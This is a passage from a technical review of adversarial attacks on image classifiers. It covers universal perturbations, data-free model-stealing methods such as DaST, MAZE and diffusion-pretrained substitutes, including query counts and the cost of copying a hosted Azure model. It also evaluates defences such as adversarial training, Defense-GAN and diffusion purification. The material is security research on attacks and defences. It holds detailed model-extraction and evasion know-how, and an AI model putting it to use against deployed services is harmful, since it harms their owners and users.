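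A generator's usual advantage is speed, which helps when an attack such as AdvGAN makes a new perturbation for every picture. Speed doesn't matter here because an attacker can store one universal perturbation and add it to any number of pictures.

A generator is useful mainly for producing many different patterns. A defender who knows one pattern might learn to detect or remove it, and a defender who wants to train a classifier on perturbed images needs varied patterns. Repeating a direct method may not produce that variety, because Mopuri and colleagues found that earlier methods gave very similar patterns in repeated runs. Changing the class of the training images might be an easier way to get it, since Zhang and colleagues found that this changed the dominant label. However, they didn't compare the resulting patterns with a generator's.

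### What the attacker still needs

All of these methods still need the weights of the target or of a similar pretrained network, although that network doesn't have to be trained on exactly the same data. Mopuri and Garg made patterns using networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on networks of the same or nearly the same design trained on Places-205, a dataset of scenes. The fooling rate changed by 4.0 points for VGG-16, 6.1 for GoogLeNet and 18.6 for CaffeNet. Patterns made from ImageNet photographs depended more on that dataset, and their fooling rates changed by 18.9, 24.5 and 30.1 points, respectively.

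If larger pixel changes are allowed, an attacker may not need a network. Zhang and colleagues added a checkerboard to photographs, changing each pixel by up to 0.1, or about 26 brightness steps. This reduced the average accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers to 25.3%, and to 20.8% when they also removed fine detail from the photographs. Li and colleagues' best method, which trains a substitute on 20 images, reduced accuracy to about 31% with the same limit. Random noise of that size left accuracy at 67.3%, so the regular pattern matters.

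The checkerboard changes each pixel more than twice as much as the other universal perturbations do, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how well it works at the tighter limit of 10 steps. The strong results at that limit all depend on a trained network. An attacker without one can try to train a copy of the target from the target's outputs for generated queries.

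## Copying a black-box classifier with generated queries

An attacker with no photographs and no network that resembles the target can still query the target and learn from its outputs. In *DaST* (data-free substitute training), Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020) used a generator to make the queries and trained a substitute model to reproduce the outputs. AdvGAN's dynamic distillation also retrains a substitute on generated images, but it starts from real ones, and class impressions require the target's weights.

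Once the substitute resembles the target, the attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute and relies on the resulting adversarial examples to fool the target too. This attack still needs an input image to perturb, so "data-free" describes only the training of the substitute.

### The game in DaST

The generator $G$ turns a latent vector into an image $x = G(z)$, and the attacker gives this image to both the target $T$ and the substitute $S$. The substitute's loss is the distance between their outputs:

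$$\mathcal{L}_S = d\big(T(x),\, S(x)\big)$$

If the target returns probabilities, $d$ is the Euclidean distance between them and the substitute's probabilities. If it returns only a label, $d$ is the cross-entropy between the substitute's probabilities and that label.

The generator looks for images on which the two networks disagree. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_G = e^{-d(T(x),\, S(x))} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_C$$

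The first term is 0.90 when the distance is 0.1 and 0.37 when it is 1. The term can't fall below zero, so the generator gains little from making a large disagreement even larger, which helps keep training stable.

As the substitute learns to match the target on one set of images, the generator produces different ones. In theory, training ends when the substitute and target agree on every possible image, and a white-box attack on the substitute would then work equally well on the target. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that training never reaches this point in practice.

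The substitute takes the place of a GAN's discriminator, but no real images enter the game. The generator could therefore keep producing images of one or two classes and leave the substitute ignorant of the rest. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues give the generator a class number $n$ along with the latent vector and add a label-control term:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = H\big(S(G(z, n)),\, n\big)$$

$H$ is the cross-entropy between the substitute's prediction and class $n$, and its weight $\alpha$ is 0.2. If the substitute gives class $n$ a probability of 10%, the term adds 0.46 to the generator's loss, and at 90% it adds 0.02. Ideally the target's output would determine whether an image belongs to class $n$, but the attacker can't get the target's gradients and has to use the substitute's.

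The generator also has a separate branch for each class. Each branch enlarges the latent vector into a rough image, and all of them feed a shared convolutional network that produces the final image. This is manageable for ten digits, but a classifier with 1,000 classes would need 1,000 branches.

The missing gradients also weaken the disagreement term. Changing $x$ affects both $T(x)$ and $S(x)$, but the attacker can calculate only the change in $S(x)$. DaST therefore trains its generator as if the target's output would stay the same.

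### A poor copy that attacks well

On MNIST, DaST's substitute classified 97.8% of the test digits correctly when trained on the target's probabilities. Zhou and colleagues attacked this substitute with the basic iterative method (BIM), also called iterative FGSM, and 96.4% of the resulting images fooled the target. With a substitute trained on the 60,000 real training digits, only 85.7% fooled it. DaST's rate fell to 64.6% when the target returned only labels.

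On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 substitute for a VGG-16 target classified only 25.15% of test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. BIM examples made on this substitute still fooled the target 59.71% of the time, about as often as examples made on a ResNet-50 trained on the real data (59.18%).

A substitute that classifies poorly might still work for an untargeted attack, which only needs gradients that point roughly out of the correct class on the target. But the success rate also depended heavily on the substitute's architecture and on the attack method.

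| Substitute | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 6.87% | 93.13% | 56.14% |
| ResNet-18 | 17.97% | 31.70% | 10.04% |
| ResNet-50 | 39.63% | 59.71% | 29.10% |

VGG-13 is a close relative of the target, which could explain the 93.13%. However, an attacker who can't see the target wouldn't know to choose VGG-13, and it was the worst of the three with FGSM. BIM and PGD are nearly the same attack, yet their rates differ by 22 to 37 percentage points. For VGG-13, the average L2 norm of the perturbations was 1.18 with BIM and 1.08 with PGD, which seems too small a difference to explain the 37-point gap.

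Chance in training may be part of the explanation. In the code repository for *DaST*, Mingyi Zhou reports that results differ from one machine to another even with every random seed fixed. Training on CIFAR-10 is also unstable, and Zhou doesn't know why. One of two logged runs collapsed, while the other reached an attack success rate of 80% after 50 epochs.

Other researchers' figures for DaST vary too. *Delving into Data* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) reports a success rate of 32.45% for PGD with a VGG-13 substitute and a VGG-16 target, while the original DaST paper reports 56.14% for the same architectures. *DST* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) reports 56.25% with a ResNet-34 substitute. A later method can therefore look far better than DaST or only slightly better, depending on which figure it is compared with.

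### Twenty million queries to a tutorial model

Zhou and colleagues also attacked a digit classifier hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They trained a substitute using only the labels the classifier returned, and BIM examples made with that substitute fooled the classifier 98.35% of the time. Examples made with a substitute trained on real digits fooled it 66.25% of the time.

The target was the example model from an Azure tutorial. Its accuracy of 91.93% is low for MNIST, and Zhou and colleagues call it too simple. They suggest that this is why the substitute overfitted when trained on probabilities and reached 96.42%, slightly less than with labels. The perturbations were large, with an average L2 norm of 4.72, or about 0.17 per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale. The published code includes a downloaded copy of the model, so users can repeat the attack without contacting Azure. The result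 shows that DaST can copy a weak digit classifier from its labels, but little about commercial image recognition.

Training the label-only substitute took 20 million queries, which would cost \$20,000 at an assumed price of \$1 per 1,000 queries. Zhou and colleagues compare DaST with the Boundary attack, which needs no substitute and searches for each adversarial example using the target's labels. The Boundary attack succeeded on every image with perturbations of about the same size, and needed an average of 671 queries per image, or \$0.67. DaST would become cheaper only after about 29,800 images, three times the size of the MNIST test set. The version of DaST that uses probabilities levelled off after 2 million queries, which lowers the break-even point to about 3,000 images.

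Zhou and colleagues argue that their queries are harder to trace because each one is different, whereas the Boundary attack sends many slight variations of one picture. That may be true of individual queries, but 20 million of them from one customer would still be conspicuous.

### Estimating the target's gradients

Two methods from 2020 use extra queries to fill in the gradient that DaST leaves out. They are *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) and the attack by Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*. Both keep the contest between a generator and a substitute. To find out how the disagreement $\mathcal{L}$ changes with the image, the attacker moves the image a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u_i$, queries the target again, and measures the difference:

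$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} n\, \frac{\mathcal{L}(x + \epsilon u_i) - \mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon}\, u_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of values in the image and $m$ is the number of directions. Suppose an image has two pixels and the true gradient is (3, 4). A step along the first pixel gives a slope of 3, and multiplying by $n = 2$ gives the estimate (6, 0). A step along the second pixel gives the estimate (0, 8). Each estimate is far from the true gradient, but their average is (3, 4).

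The attacker estimates the gradient with respect to the image and passes it back through the generator, whose weights are known. This is much easier than estimating a gradient for the weights directly, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while a generator may have millions of weights.

Each generated image in a generator update needs one query for itself and one for each of its $m$ shifted copies. If a training round has $N_G$ generator updates and $N_S$ substitute updates on batches of $B$ images, it takes

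$$B\,\big(N_G(m+1) + N_S\big)$$

queries. MAZE uses ten directions, one generator update and five substitute updates on batches of 128, which makes 2,048 queries per round. Truong and colleagues use a single direction and batches of 256, which makes 1,792. With ten directions, 69% of the queries go to training the generator. With one direction the share is 29%.

In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a single random direction is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. But the measured difference shows whether to move forwards or backwards along it, so the step still increases the disagreement. When Truong and colleagues reversed the sign half the time, the copy never exceeded 20% accuracy. With the correct sign, it reached 85% on CIFAR-10 after about 10 million queries using one direction, compared with 20 million using ten. Many rough steps therefore used queries more efficiently than fewer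 accurate ones. MAZE had reported the opposite, that its generator couldn't learn on CIFAR-10 from so few directions.

The loss may be one reason for the difference. MAZE compares the two lists of probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, whose gradients shrink as the copy improves, so the generator learns less and less. Truong and colleagues instead add up the absolute differences between the logits. In their own system, this change raised the copy's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1%.

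Services usually return probabilities, so the attacker must first recover the logits. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant shared by all classes. Logits of 2, 0 and −2 give probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, whose logarithms are −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. Subtracting their mean, −2.14, restores the original logits. This works because the average logit of the tested classifiers was almost exactly zero. Without the correction, accuracy was 73.2%.

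Truong and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that had 95.5% accuracy. Their copy reached 88.1% after 20 million queries and 89.9% after 30 million. The MAZE paper reports 89.85% after 30 million, but when Truong and colleagues reimplemented MAZE from its description, they got no higher than 45.6%. They write that its authors declined to share the code. Truong and colleagues' query budget excludes the queries spent on tuning, and they say the result can be sensitive to tuning, so an attacker starting from nothing would probably pay more than \$20,000.

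How much the generator contributes also depends on the task. For SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Truong and colleagues got a copy with over 84% accuracy by querying the target with random noise, and the generator raised this to 95.2%. The digits in DaST's Azure experiment may have been a similarly easy case. For CIFAR-10, Truong and colleagues also queried the target with real images from other datasets. Photographs from CIFAR-100, a closely related dataset, gave 93.5% accuracy, better than the generator. House numbers gave at most 66.6% and MNIST digits 37.2%. A generator is therefore most useful when the attacker can't find images that resemble the target's training data.

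### When the target returns only a label

Forward differences rarely work if the target returns only a label. Changing an image by a thousandth of a unit almost never changes the label, so the measured difference is nearly always zero.

Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, use the gradients of the copy instead. Their generator doesn't look for disagreement at all. It has a discriminator, which compares its output with a set of stand-in images, and a loss that rewards a balanced mixture of classes:

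$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \sum_j a_j \log a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the average probability that the copy gives to class $j$ over a batch. With ten classes, the loss is 0 if all the images fall into the same class and reaches its minimum, −2.30, if they are spread evenly. The loss depends only on the copy's outputs, so the attacker can differentiate it without further queries and uses the target's labels only to train the copy. As the copy improves, its predictions show more accurately which classes are missing.

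The attack proceeds in three stages:

1. Train a GAN on the stand-in images, without using the target.
2. Label an initial set of images with 50,000 queries, train a rough copy on them, and use that copy to make the generator's output more balanced. Then spend another 50,000 queries on a new copy.
3. Alternate between updating the generator and the copy until the budget of 8 million queries runs out.

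For the version without real data, Sanyal and colleagues drew 50,000 pictures of random triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles on plain backgrounds. The resulting copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 84.51% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for the original. When they used photographs from 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes instead, the copy reached 92.06%. An earlier label-only method, ZSDB3KD, had reached 50.2% on a similar target after 4 billion queries.

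*Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (Beetham, Kardan and colleagues, 2023) objects that drawn shapes break the data-free setting. Although the shapes are not real images, they give the generator a person's idea of what objects look like, with clear edges and filled surfaces. The shapes are less useful for harder tasks. On the 100-class CIFAR-100, the copy reached 43.56% with shapes and 72.83% with CIFAR-10 photographs.

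Beetham and colleagues avoid gradient estimation in another way, by training two copies at once. If the copies label an image differently, at least one of them must disagree with the target. The generator can search for such images using only the copies' gradients, without extra queries to estimate the target's gradient.

### Queries near the decision boundary

An accurate copy can still be a poor basis for an attack. When Wang, Yin and colleagues trained a substitute on the target's own CIFAR-10 training images, PGD examples made with it fooled the VGG-16 target only 23.15% of the time, a lower rate than they reported for DaST.

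A substitute trained on ordinary photographs can be accurate but still have its boundaries in the wrong place. *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the fact that most such photographs lie far from the boundary. If images were arranged on a line from 0 to 1, the target might change its label from "cat" to "dog" at 0.6 and the substitute at 0.4. The two models would agree on queries at 0.1 and 0.9. Only a query between 0.4 and 0.6 would reveal the error, and an adversarial example has to cross this part of the line.

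The argument applies especially to targets that return only labels, because a label is the same everywhere on one side of the decision boundary, while probabilities can indicate how far a query is from it.

*Delving into Data* perturbs the generated images until the current substitute mislabels them, then adds these adversarial examples to the queries to get closer to the decision boundary. This and a generator designed to produce more varied images raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 32.45% to 42.31%.

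Sun and colleagues train the generator to place its images there directly. Let $Z_k$ be the substitute's logit for the requested class $k$. Their boundary loss reuses the Carlini-Wagner comparison and is smallest when the two leading classes are level. For a single image it amounts to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \Big|\max_{i \neq k} Z_i - Z_k\Big|$$

A separate cross-entropy term keeps the requested class as the top prediction, so the two terms together pull the image to a point just inside that class's boundary. A diversity loss spreads the images of each class along its boundaries with all the other classes, so they don't gather at one boundary.

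The method's third network, a discriminator, compares the generated images with 4,000 photographs unrelated to the target's task. Sun and colleagues reason that searching the whole space of possible images wastes queries, and that even irrelevant photographs narrow the search. The table gives the success rates of untargeted PGD attacks against a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. Knockoff, an older method, queries the target with the photographs themselves.

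| Method | Target returns probabilities | Target returns labels |
|---|---|---|
| Knockoff, 4,000 bird photographs | 21.36% | 15.65% |
| Knockoff, 4,000 photographs of places | 22.04% | 16.86% |
| DaST | 32.45% | 19.34% |
| Sun and colleagues, birds | 75.51% | 73.57% |
| Sun and colleagues, places | 77.54% | 75.00% |

The improvement is large, particularly with labels alone, but the comparison with DaST exaggerates it. Sun and colleagues apparently took their DaST figures for probabilities from *Delving into Data*, since the two sets match exactly for all nine targets. Compared with the 56.14% in the original DaST paper, the gain is about 20 points instead of 43 to 45. The new method also depends much less on the substitute. Across six other architectures, its success rate with probabilities stayed between 73.0% and 79.3%.

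The experiments don't show whether the 4,000 photographs matter. With only the label-control term, the success rate was 18.60%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 28.59%. Adding either the boundary loss or the diversity loss as well raised it to about 50%, and adding both raised it to 77.54%. But Sun and colleagues didn't test those two losses without the discriminator. Using 1,000 photographs instead of 5,000 made little difference. The bird photographs are also partly related to the target, since "bird" is one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, although they worked slightly less well than the photographs of places.

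DST changes the substitute instead of the queries. Small gates in the substitute's network learn which blocks of layers to skip, which adapts its architecture to the target. A second loss compares the distances between outputs within a batch, so the substitute also learns which images get similar outputs from the target. On the Azure digit model, DST reached a success rate of 95.02% with 9 million training queries, compared with 15 million queries for *Delving into Data*, 20 million for DaST and 30 million for MAZE. The Boundary attack had a higher success rate, 99.32%, and used 702 queries per image, so DST would save queries only after about 12,800 images.

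### Diffusion models as a source of queries

A new generator starts by producing noise, and the attacker pays for every query made with it. *DiMEx* (2026) calls this waste the "cold start" problem. *Towards Efficient Data Free Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2022) points out that training the generator against the substitute can also fail to converge, and changes how the two work together to save queries. A pretrained diffusion model avoids both problems because it can generate recognisable objects before the first query.

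Shao, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks*, first prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of the target's classes. The resulting images were varied but often unsuitable, and included drawings, landscapes and text. For some classes, the target classified fewer than 10% of the images as the intended object.

Shao and colleagues add a little noise to each picture and keep those for which the target's output hardly changes. This is a form of membership inference, a way to guess whether an image was in a classifier's training set. The idea is that training images tend to lie well inside their class. They then vary the latent codes of the selected pictures and use them to guide Stable Diffusion towards more pictures of the same kind. They report higher attack success with fewer queries than GAN-based methods, and better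 results than training the substitute on the target's full training set.

This selection favours images far from the decision boundary, whereas Sun and colleagues recommend images close to it. The two approaches may suit different stages of training, although neither paper tests whether a new substitute has to learn what each class looks like before it helps to correct the exact position of its boundaries.

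*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) gives the clearest measurements of the saving. It pretrains the substitute on diffusion-generated images before querying the target. On CIFAR-10, the substitute reached 84.2% accuracy with 10,000 queries, and its BIM examples fooled the target 68.79% of the time. With 200,000 queries, these figures rose to 87.8% and 99.32%. Accuracy and attack success rose together here, unlike in the comparison of DaST with real training data.

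The table shows what copying each CIFAR-10 classifier would cost at the assumed price of \$1 per 1,000 queries. The target classifiers differ, so small differences in the copies' accuracy mean little.

| Method | Queries | Cost | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MAZE* | 30 million | \$30,000 | 89.9% |
| Truong and colleagues | 20 million | \$20,000 | 88.1% |
| Sanyal and colleagues, labels only, drawn shapes | 8 million | \$8,000 | 84.5% |
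| Diffusion pretraining | 200,000 | \$200 | 87.8% |
| Diffusion pretraining | 10,000 | \$10 | 84.2% |

Diffusion pretraining matches Truong and colleagues' accuracy with a hundredth of the queries, but much of that accuracy probably comes from the pretraining rather than from copying the classifier. The substitute learned what cats and trucks look like from a diffusion model trained on other people's photographs. That model can easily draw CIFAR-10's classes because they are everyday objects. A substitute for a classifier of unusual medical scans or factory defects would probably start from a much lower accuracy.

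Other recent attacks also use far fewer queries than the early ones. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) describes its data-free attack as the first to work with fewer than 40,000 queries. *DiMEx* is typically limited to 100,000 and searches the latent space of a diffusion model for informative queries. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that a hybrid of diffusion model and GAN can also improve copies of targets trained to resist adversarial examples.

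These low budgets are still unusual. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of model stealing, found that data-free attacks need an average of more than 100 queries per image in the target's training set, or over 5 million for CIFAR-10. It concludes that needing so many queries probably makes the attacks useless in practice. It also concludes that nobody knows whether they would work on complex, high-resolution images, and most of the results above come from images only 32 pixels wide.

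The number of queries matters less if the classifier runs on the attacker's own device. On the project page for *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong and colleagues call this the bigger threat because queries to such a model are usually free and unlimited. An online service can charge for queries, count them, or change its replies to make a copy less accurate. *MISLEADER* (2025) proposes changing the replies by answering with an ensemble of models.

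## Defences and tests against robust classifiers

Most of the classifiers in the experiments so far had no protection. A defender can train a classifier to resist adversarial examples, clean each image before classifying it, or try to stop attackers from copying the classifier.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises a classifier's average loss on its training images. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst perturbed version of each image:

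$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack to approximate it. For each batch, the defender attacks the current network and then updates its weights to classify the perturbed images correctly. The early version used FGSM, while Mądry and colleagues use PGD. A third version, ensemble adversarial training, adds FGSM examples made on other networks.

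PGD training has held up better than most defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences accepted at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network still classified 47% of images correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness steps. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng and colleagues) later reduced the accuracy of a similar network to 44.71%. Athalye and colleagues also note that training on L-infinity perturbations gives only limited robustness to changes measured in other norms, and that the method is hard to apply to ImageNet.

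### AdvGAN against defended classifiers

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN on classifiers with all three kinds of adversarial training. They trained each generator against an undefended network and then gave its images to a defended network of the same design. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Classifier | FGSM training | Ensemble training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 8.0% | 6.3% | 5.6% |
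| MNIST, model B | 7.2% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| MNIST, model C | 18.7% | 13.5% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 16.0% | 14.3% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 14.3% | 13.9% | 20.8% |

AdvGAN did better than FGSM and an optimisation attack in 14 of the 15 cases. The exception was model B with PGD training, where FGSM reached 9.0%. None of the three attacks used the defended network's gradients, so the test measures how well examples transfer to a defended network. An attacker who knew about the defence would train the generator against the defended network.

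The CIFAR-10 success rates are highest against PGD training, which is usually the strongest of the three defences. This may be because adversarial training often lowers accuracy on clean images, and those extra mistakes would raise the success rates if every wrong label counts as a success. FGSM's rate on ResNet-32 was also highest against PGD training, at 22.8%.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on a black-box target, using a distilled substitute. On MNIST, AdvGAN succeeded 10.3% to 12.2% of the time, compared with at most 3.5% for transferred examples from the other two attacks. On CIFAR-10, its lead over FGSM was only 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. The MNIST target was model B, against which the black-box attack did better than the white-box attack in the table. The substitute had model C's architecture, and generators trained against model C also had the highest MNIST rates in the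 table. Which network the generator is trained against may therefore matter more here than access to the target.

### The MNIST challenge

AdvGAN's best-known results come from a public contest, the *mnist challenge* (2017). Mądry's group trained a digit classifier on PGD examples, published its code and architecture, and kept its weights secret. Entrants submitted perturbed versions of the 10,000 test digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.3. The score was the classifier's accuracy on these images, so lower was better.

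AdvGAN came first, leaving the classifier with 92.76% accuracy, so it mislabelled only 7.24% of the digits. Xiao and colleagues write that their attack achieved "92.76% accuracy", which can be misread as its success rate. Their other figure, 88.93%, is also remaining accuracy, but on a different network whose weights were public.

After the contest, the organisers released the secret weights and opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks. All the results below are for the originally secret network.

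| Attack | Used the network's weights | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on three adversarially trained copies | no | 93.54% |
| AdvGAN | no | 92.76% |
| PGD, 100 steps | yes | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | yes | 89.62% |
| Square Attack (2020) | no, only its scores | 88.25% |
| Guided Local Attack (2021) | yes | 88.00% |

AdvGAN, without access to the network's weights, did almost as well as a single run of PGD with access to them. But restarting PGD from 50 random points fooled the network on about 300 more digits than AdvGAN did, and the best later attack fooled it on 476 more than AdvGAN. The Square Attack didn't need gradients either. It adds random squares to the image and keeps those that increase the classifier's error (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021, *Back in Black*). Unlike AdvGAN's contest entry, it needs many queries to the target.

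AdvGAN cut the public network's accuracy to 88.93%, well below the 93.66% under PGD. Restarts lowered accuracy under PGD by 2.9 points on the secret network, so they would probably have closed much of the gap on the public network.

Current robustness tests rely mainly on attacks that optimise each image separately. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which Hein and colleagues describe as an ensemble of white-box and black-box attacks. *NADD* (2026) proposes a new defence and tests it with RobustBench and versions of PGD. A tester wants to find the worst perturbation for each image and can spend thousands of steps looking for it, so a generator's speed matters little. A generator's failure on an image also doesn't show that no better perturbation exists.

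Generators are more useful for testing what these benchmarks leave out. PGD training and certified defences cover small changes to known images, but AT-GAN and the generators from Song and colleagues fooled classifiers defended in these ways with entirely new images. People still have to check what those images show, so the tests are hard to turn into an automatic benchmark.

### Defense-GAN

A GAN can also protect a classifier. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, train a GAN on clean images and use its generator $G$ to replace every image that reaches the classifier. For an input $x$, the defence searches for the latent vector whose picture is closest:

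$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

The classifier then receives $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. If the generator can produce only clean digits, it should reproduce the digit but not the perturbation. In the main tests, the search took 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points, or 2,000 forward and backward passes through the generator for every image. More steps improved accuracy on clean images, but beyond a certain point the search also reproduced the adversarial noise.

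On MNIST, four classifiers with this defence kept 91.6% to 98.9% accuracy under three white-box attacks. Without it, their accuracy was between 1.7% and 33.1%. Accuracy with the defence was lower on Fashion-MNIST, ranging from 62.9% to 89.6% under FGSM and a randomised version of it.

In the paper's MNIST tests, FGSM with the same perturbation limit left 95.6% to 98.9% accuracy when the attacker had full access to the classifier, but 88.4% to 93.6% when the attacker had only a substitute model. On Fashion-MNIST, one classifier kept 87.9% accuracy in the white-box test and no more than 58.6% in the black-box tests. Extra knowledge can't make the best available attack weaker, so the white-box attacks can't have been the strongest available.

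Athalye and colleagues call the underlying problem obfuscated gradients. A defence can make gradients missing, random or useless without removing the adversarial examples. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow, although a larger change may still fool the classifier. In Defense-GAN, the gradient has to pass back through hundreds of search steps, which Samangouei and colleagues present as an advantage of their method.

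An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Athalye and colleagues made two against Defense-GAN on MNIST. The first searched for images that the generator can produce and the classifier mislabels, much as Song and colleagues' latent search does. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return such an image unchanged, because the closest image the generator can make is the image itself. Athalye and colleagues conclude that the principle behind the defence gives 0% accuracy.

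Defense-GAN's real search is imperfect and often returns a slightly different picture, which can undo the attack. The second attack therefore approximated the gradient of the whole defence. It succeeded 45% of the time, leaving the classifier 55% accurate. Part of Defense-GAN's remaining robustness therefore comes from errors in its search, and a more accurate search could make it easier to attack.

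Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of the nine defences they studied relied on obfuscated gradients. They defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. The accuracy of PixelDefend, which also uses a generative model to clean images, fell from a reported 46% on CIFAR-10 to 9%. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more published defences, despite attempts in the original papers to test them with adaptive attacks.

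### Reconstruction with an untrained network

Defense-GAN needs a generator trained on suitable images. *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense* avoids this by fitting an untrained network to each incoming image. Such a network fits fine perturbations last, so some of its early reconstructions should be clean.

It is hard to know when to stop the reconstruction because the defender has no clean image for comparison. The method therefore tracks the classifier's label as the reconstruction improves. A label change suggests that the reconstruction has crossed a decision boundary, perhaps because the perturbation has started to return. The defence finds images on these boundaries, moves each one slightly away from the suspicious input, and averages up to 15 of them. The classifier then labels the average.

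On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, PGD with a limit of 8 brightness steps reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero without the defence and to 83.1% with it. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.9% to 85.6%. The attacker in this test didn't know about the defence, and PGD was the easiest attack to undo at that limit. With the defence, accuracy was only 60.1% against FGSM, which is normally a much weaker attack. FGSM's large changes also survived image processing well in Gittings and colleagues' tests.

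The paper also tests its defence against attackers who know about it, and the defence did better than four earlier ones. But these tests were fairly light. The reported gradient attacks used 15 steps, while Athalye and colleagues use 100 to 10,000, and the query attack made at most 2,500 queries per image. The 83.1% therefore shows that the defence removes many ready-made perturbations, but gives little idea of its accuracy against a determined attacker.

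### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models can also clean an image. The defender adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. The classifier needs no retraining. DiffPure, an influential version of this defence, originally reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of up to 8 brightness steps.

DiffPure's originally reported accuracy was well above the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network kept at the same limit, but later tests put DiffPure below that figure. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a re-evaluation that measured 45.83%. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) measured 42.75% in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*.

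The main difference is whether the gradient is exact. To calculate it exactly, an attacker has to work back through every denoising step, and storing the calculations for all the steps at once takes too much memory. The original DiffPure test used an approximation. Du and colleagues store only the image between steps and recalculate the rest when needed, which takes longer but gives the exact gradient. For another diffusion purifier, they measured 35.29% accuracy, compared with 54.69% reported for an earlier attack.

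These figures are harder to interpret because each run adds different noise, so the same image can receive different labels. Du and colleagues therefore average the classifier's output over many runs. Using 50 runs per image instead of one raised DiffPure's accuracy on clean images from 89.0% to 93.33%, but lowered its accuracy under attack from 45.69% to 42.75%. Averaging removed chance mistakes on clean images, but it also removed some correct labels that attacked images had received by chance.

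*Keep It Real* (2025) reports a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% for a diffusion purifier after 100 steps of PGD. The test used 64 images and took two days on two high-end graphics cards. Du and colleagues warn that counting an attack as successful the first time a random defence fails can exaggerate the attack's success, so worst-case figures are not directly comparable with averages.

Even careful tests may stop the attack too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) examines purifiers that clean web pages before an AI agent reads them. Running the attack for longer and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15. When the attack could change pixels by half the full brightness range, the two purifiers kept 30% and 35% accuracy on ten pages. Such large changes can erase most of what a page shows, so a stronger attack would probably lower accuracy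 further. *NADD* still uses the approximate gradient where the exact one takes too much computation, which makes its robustness figures less certain.

### Training on generated examples

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because the defender has to attack every batch before training on it. Ten PGD steps add ten forward and backward passes through the classifier to the one that updates its weights. A generator could supply the adversarial examples instead. At the speeds reported for AdvGAN and PGD, perturbing all 60,000 MNIST training images once would take less than 0.6 seconds with the generator and 42 seconds with PGD.

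The saving in computation is smaller in practice because the generator also has to be trained. A classifier trained against a fixed generator can learn to recognise that generator's patterns and remain vulnerable to others. The defender can instead update the generator for every batch, but each update needs its own pass through both networks. This would still take less computation than ten PGD steps unless the generator is much larger than the classifier.

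Training on a generator's examples would probably give lower robust accuracy than PGD training. The inner maximisation requires the worst perturbation of each image, and a generator has to approximate all of them with a single set of weights. Athalye and colleagues show what can happen when the training attack is too weak. A defence called thermometer encoding, which turns each brightness value into a row of zeros and ones, had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the attack used in its training. A stronger attack reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% of the ordinary PGD-trained network. Xiao and colleagues suggest using AdvGAN to generate training examples but don't test this.

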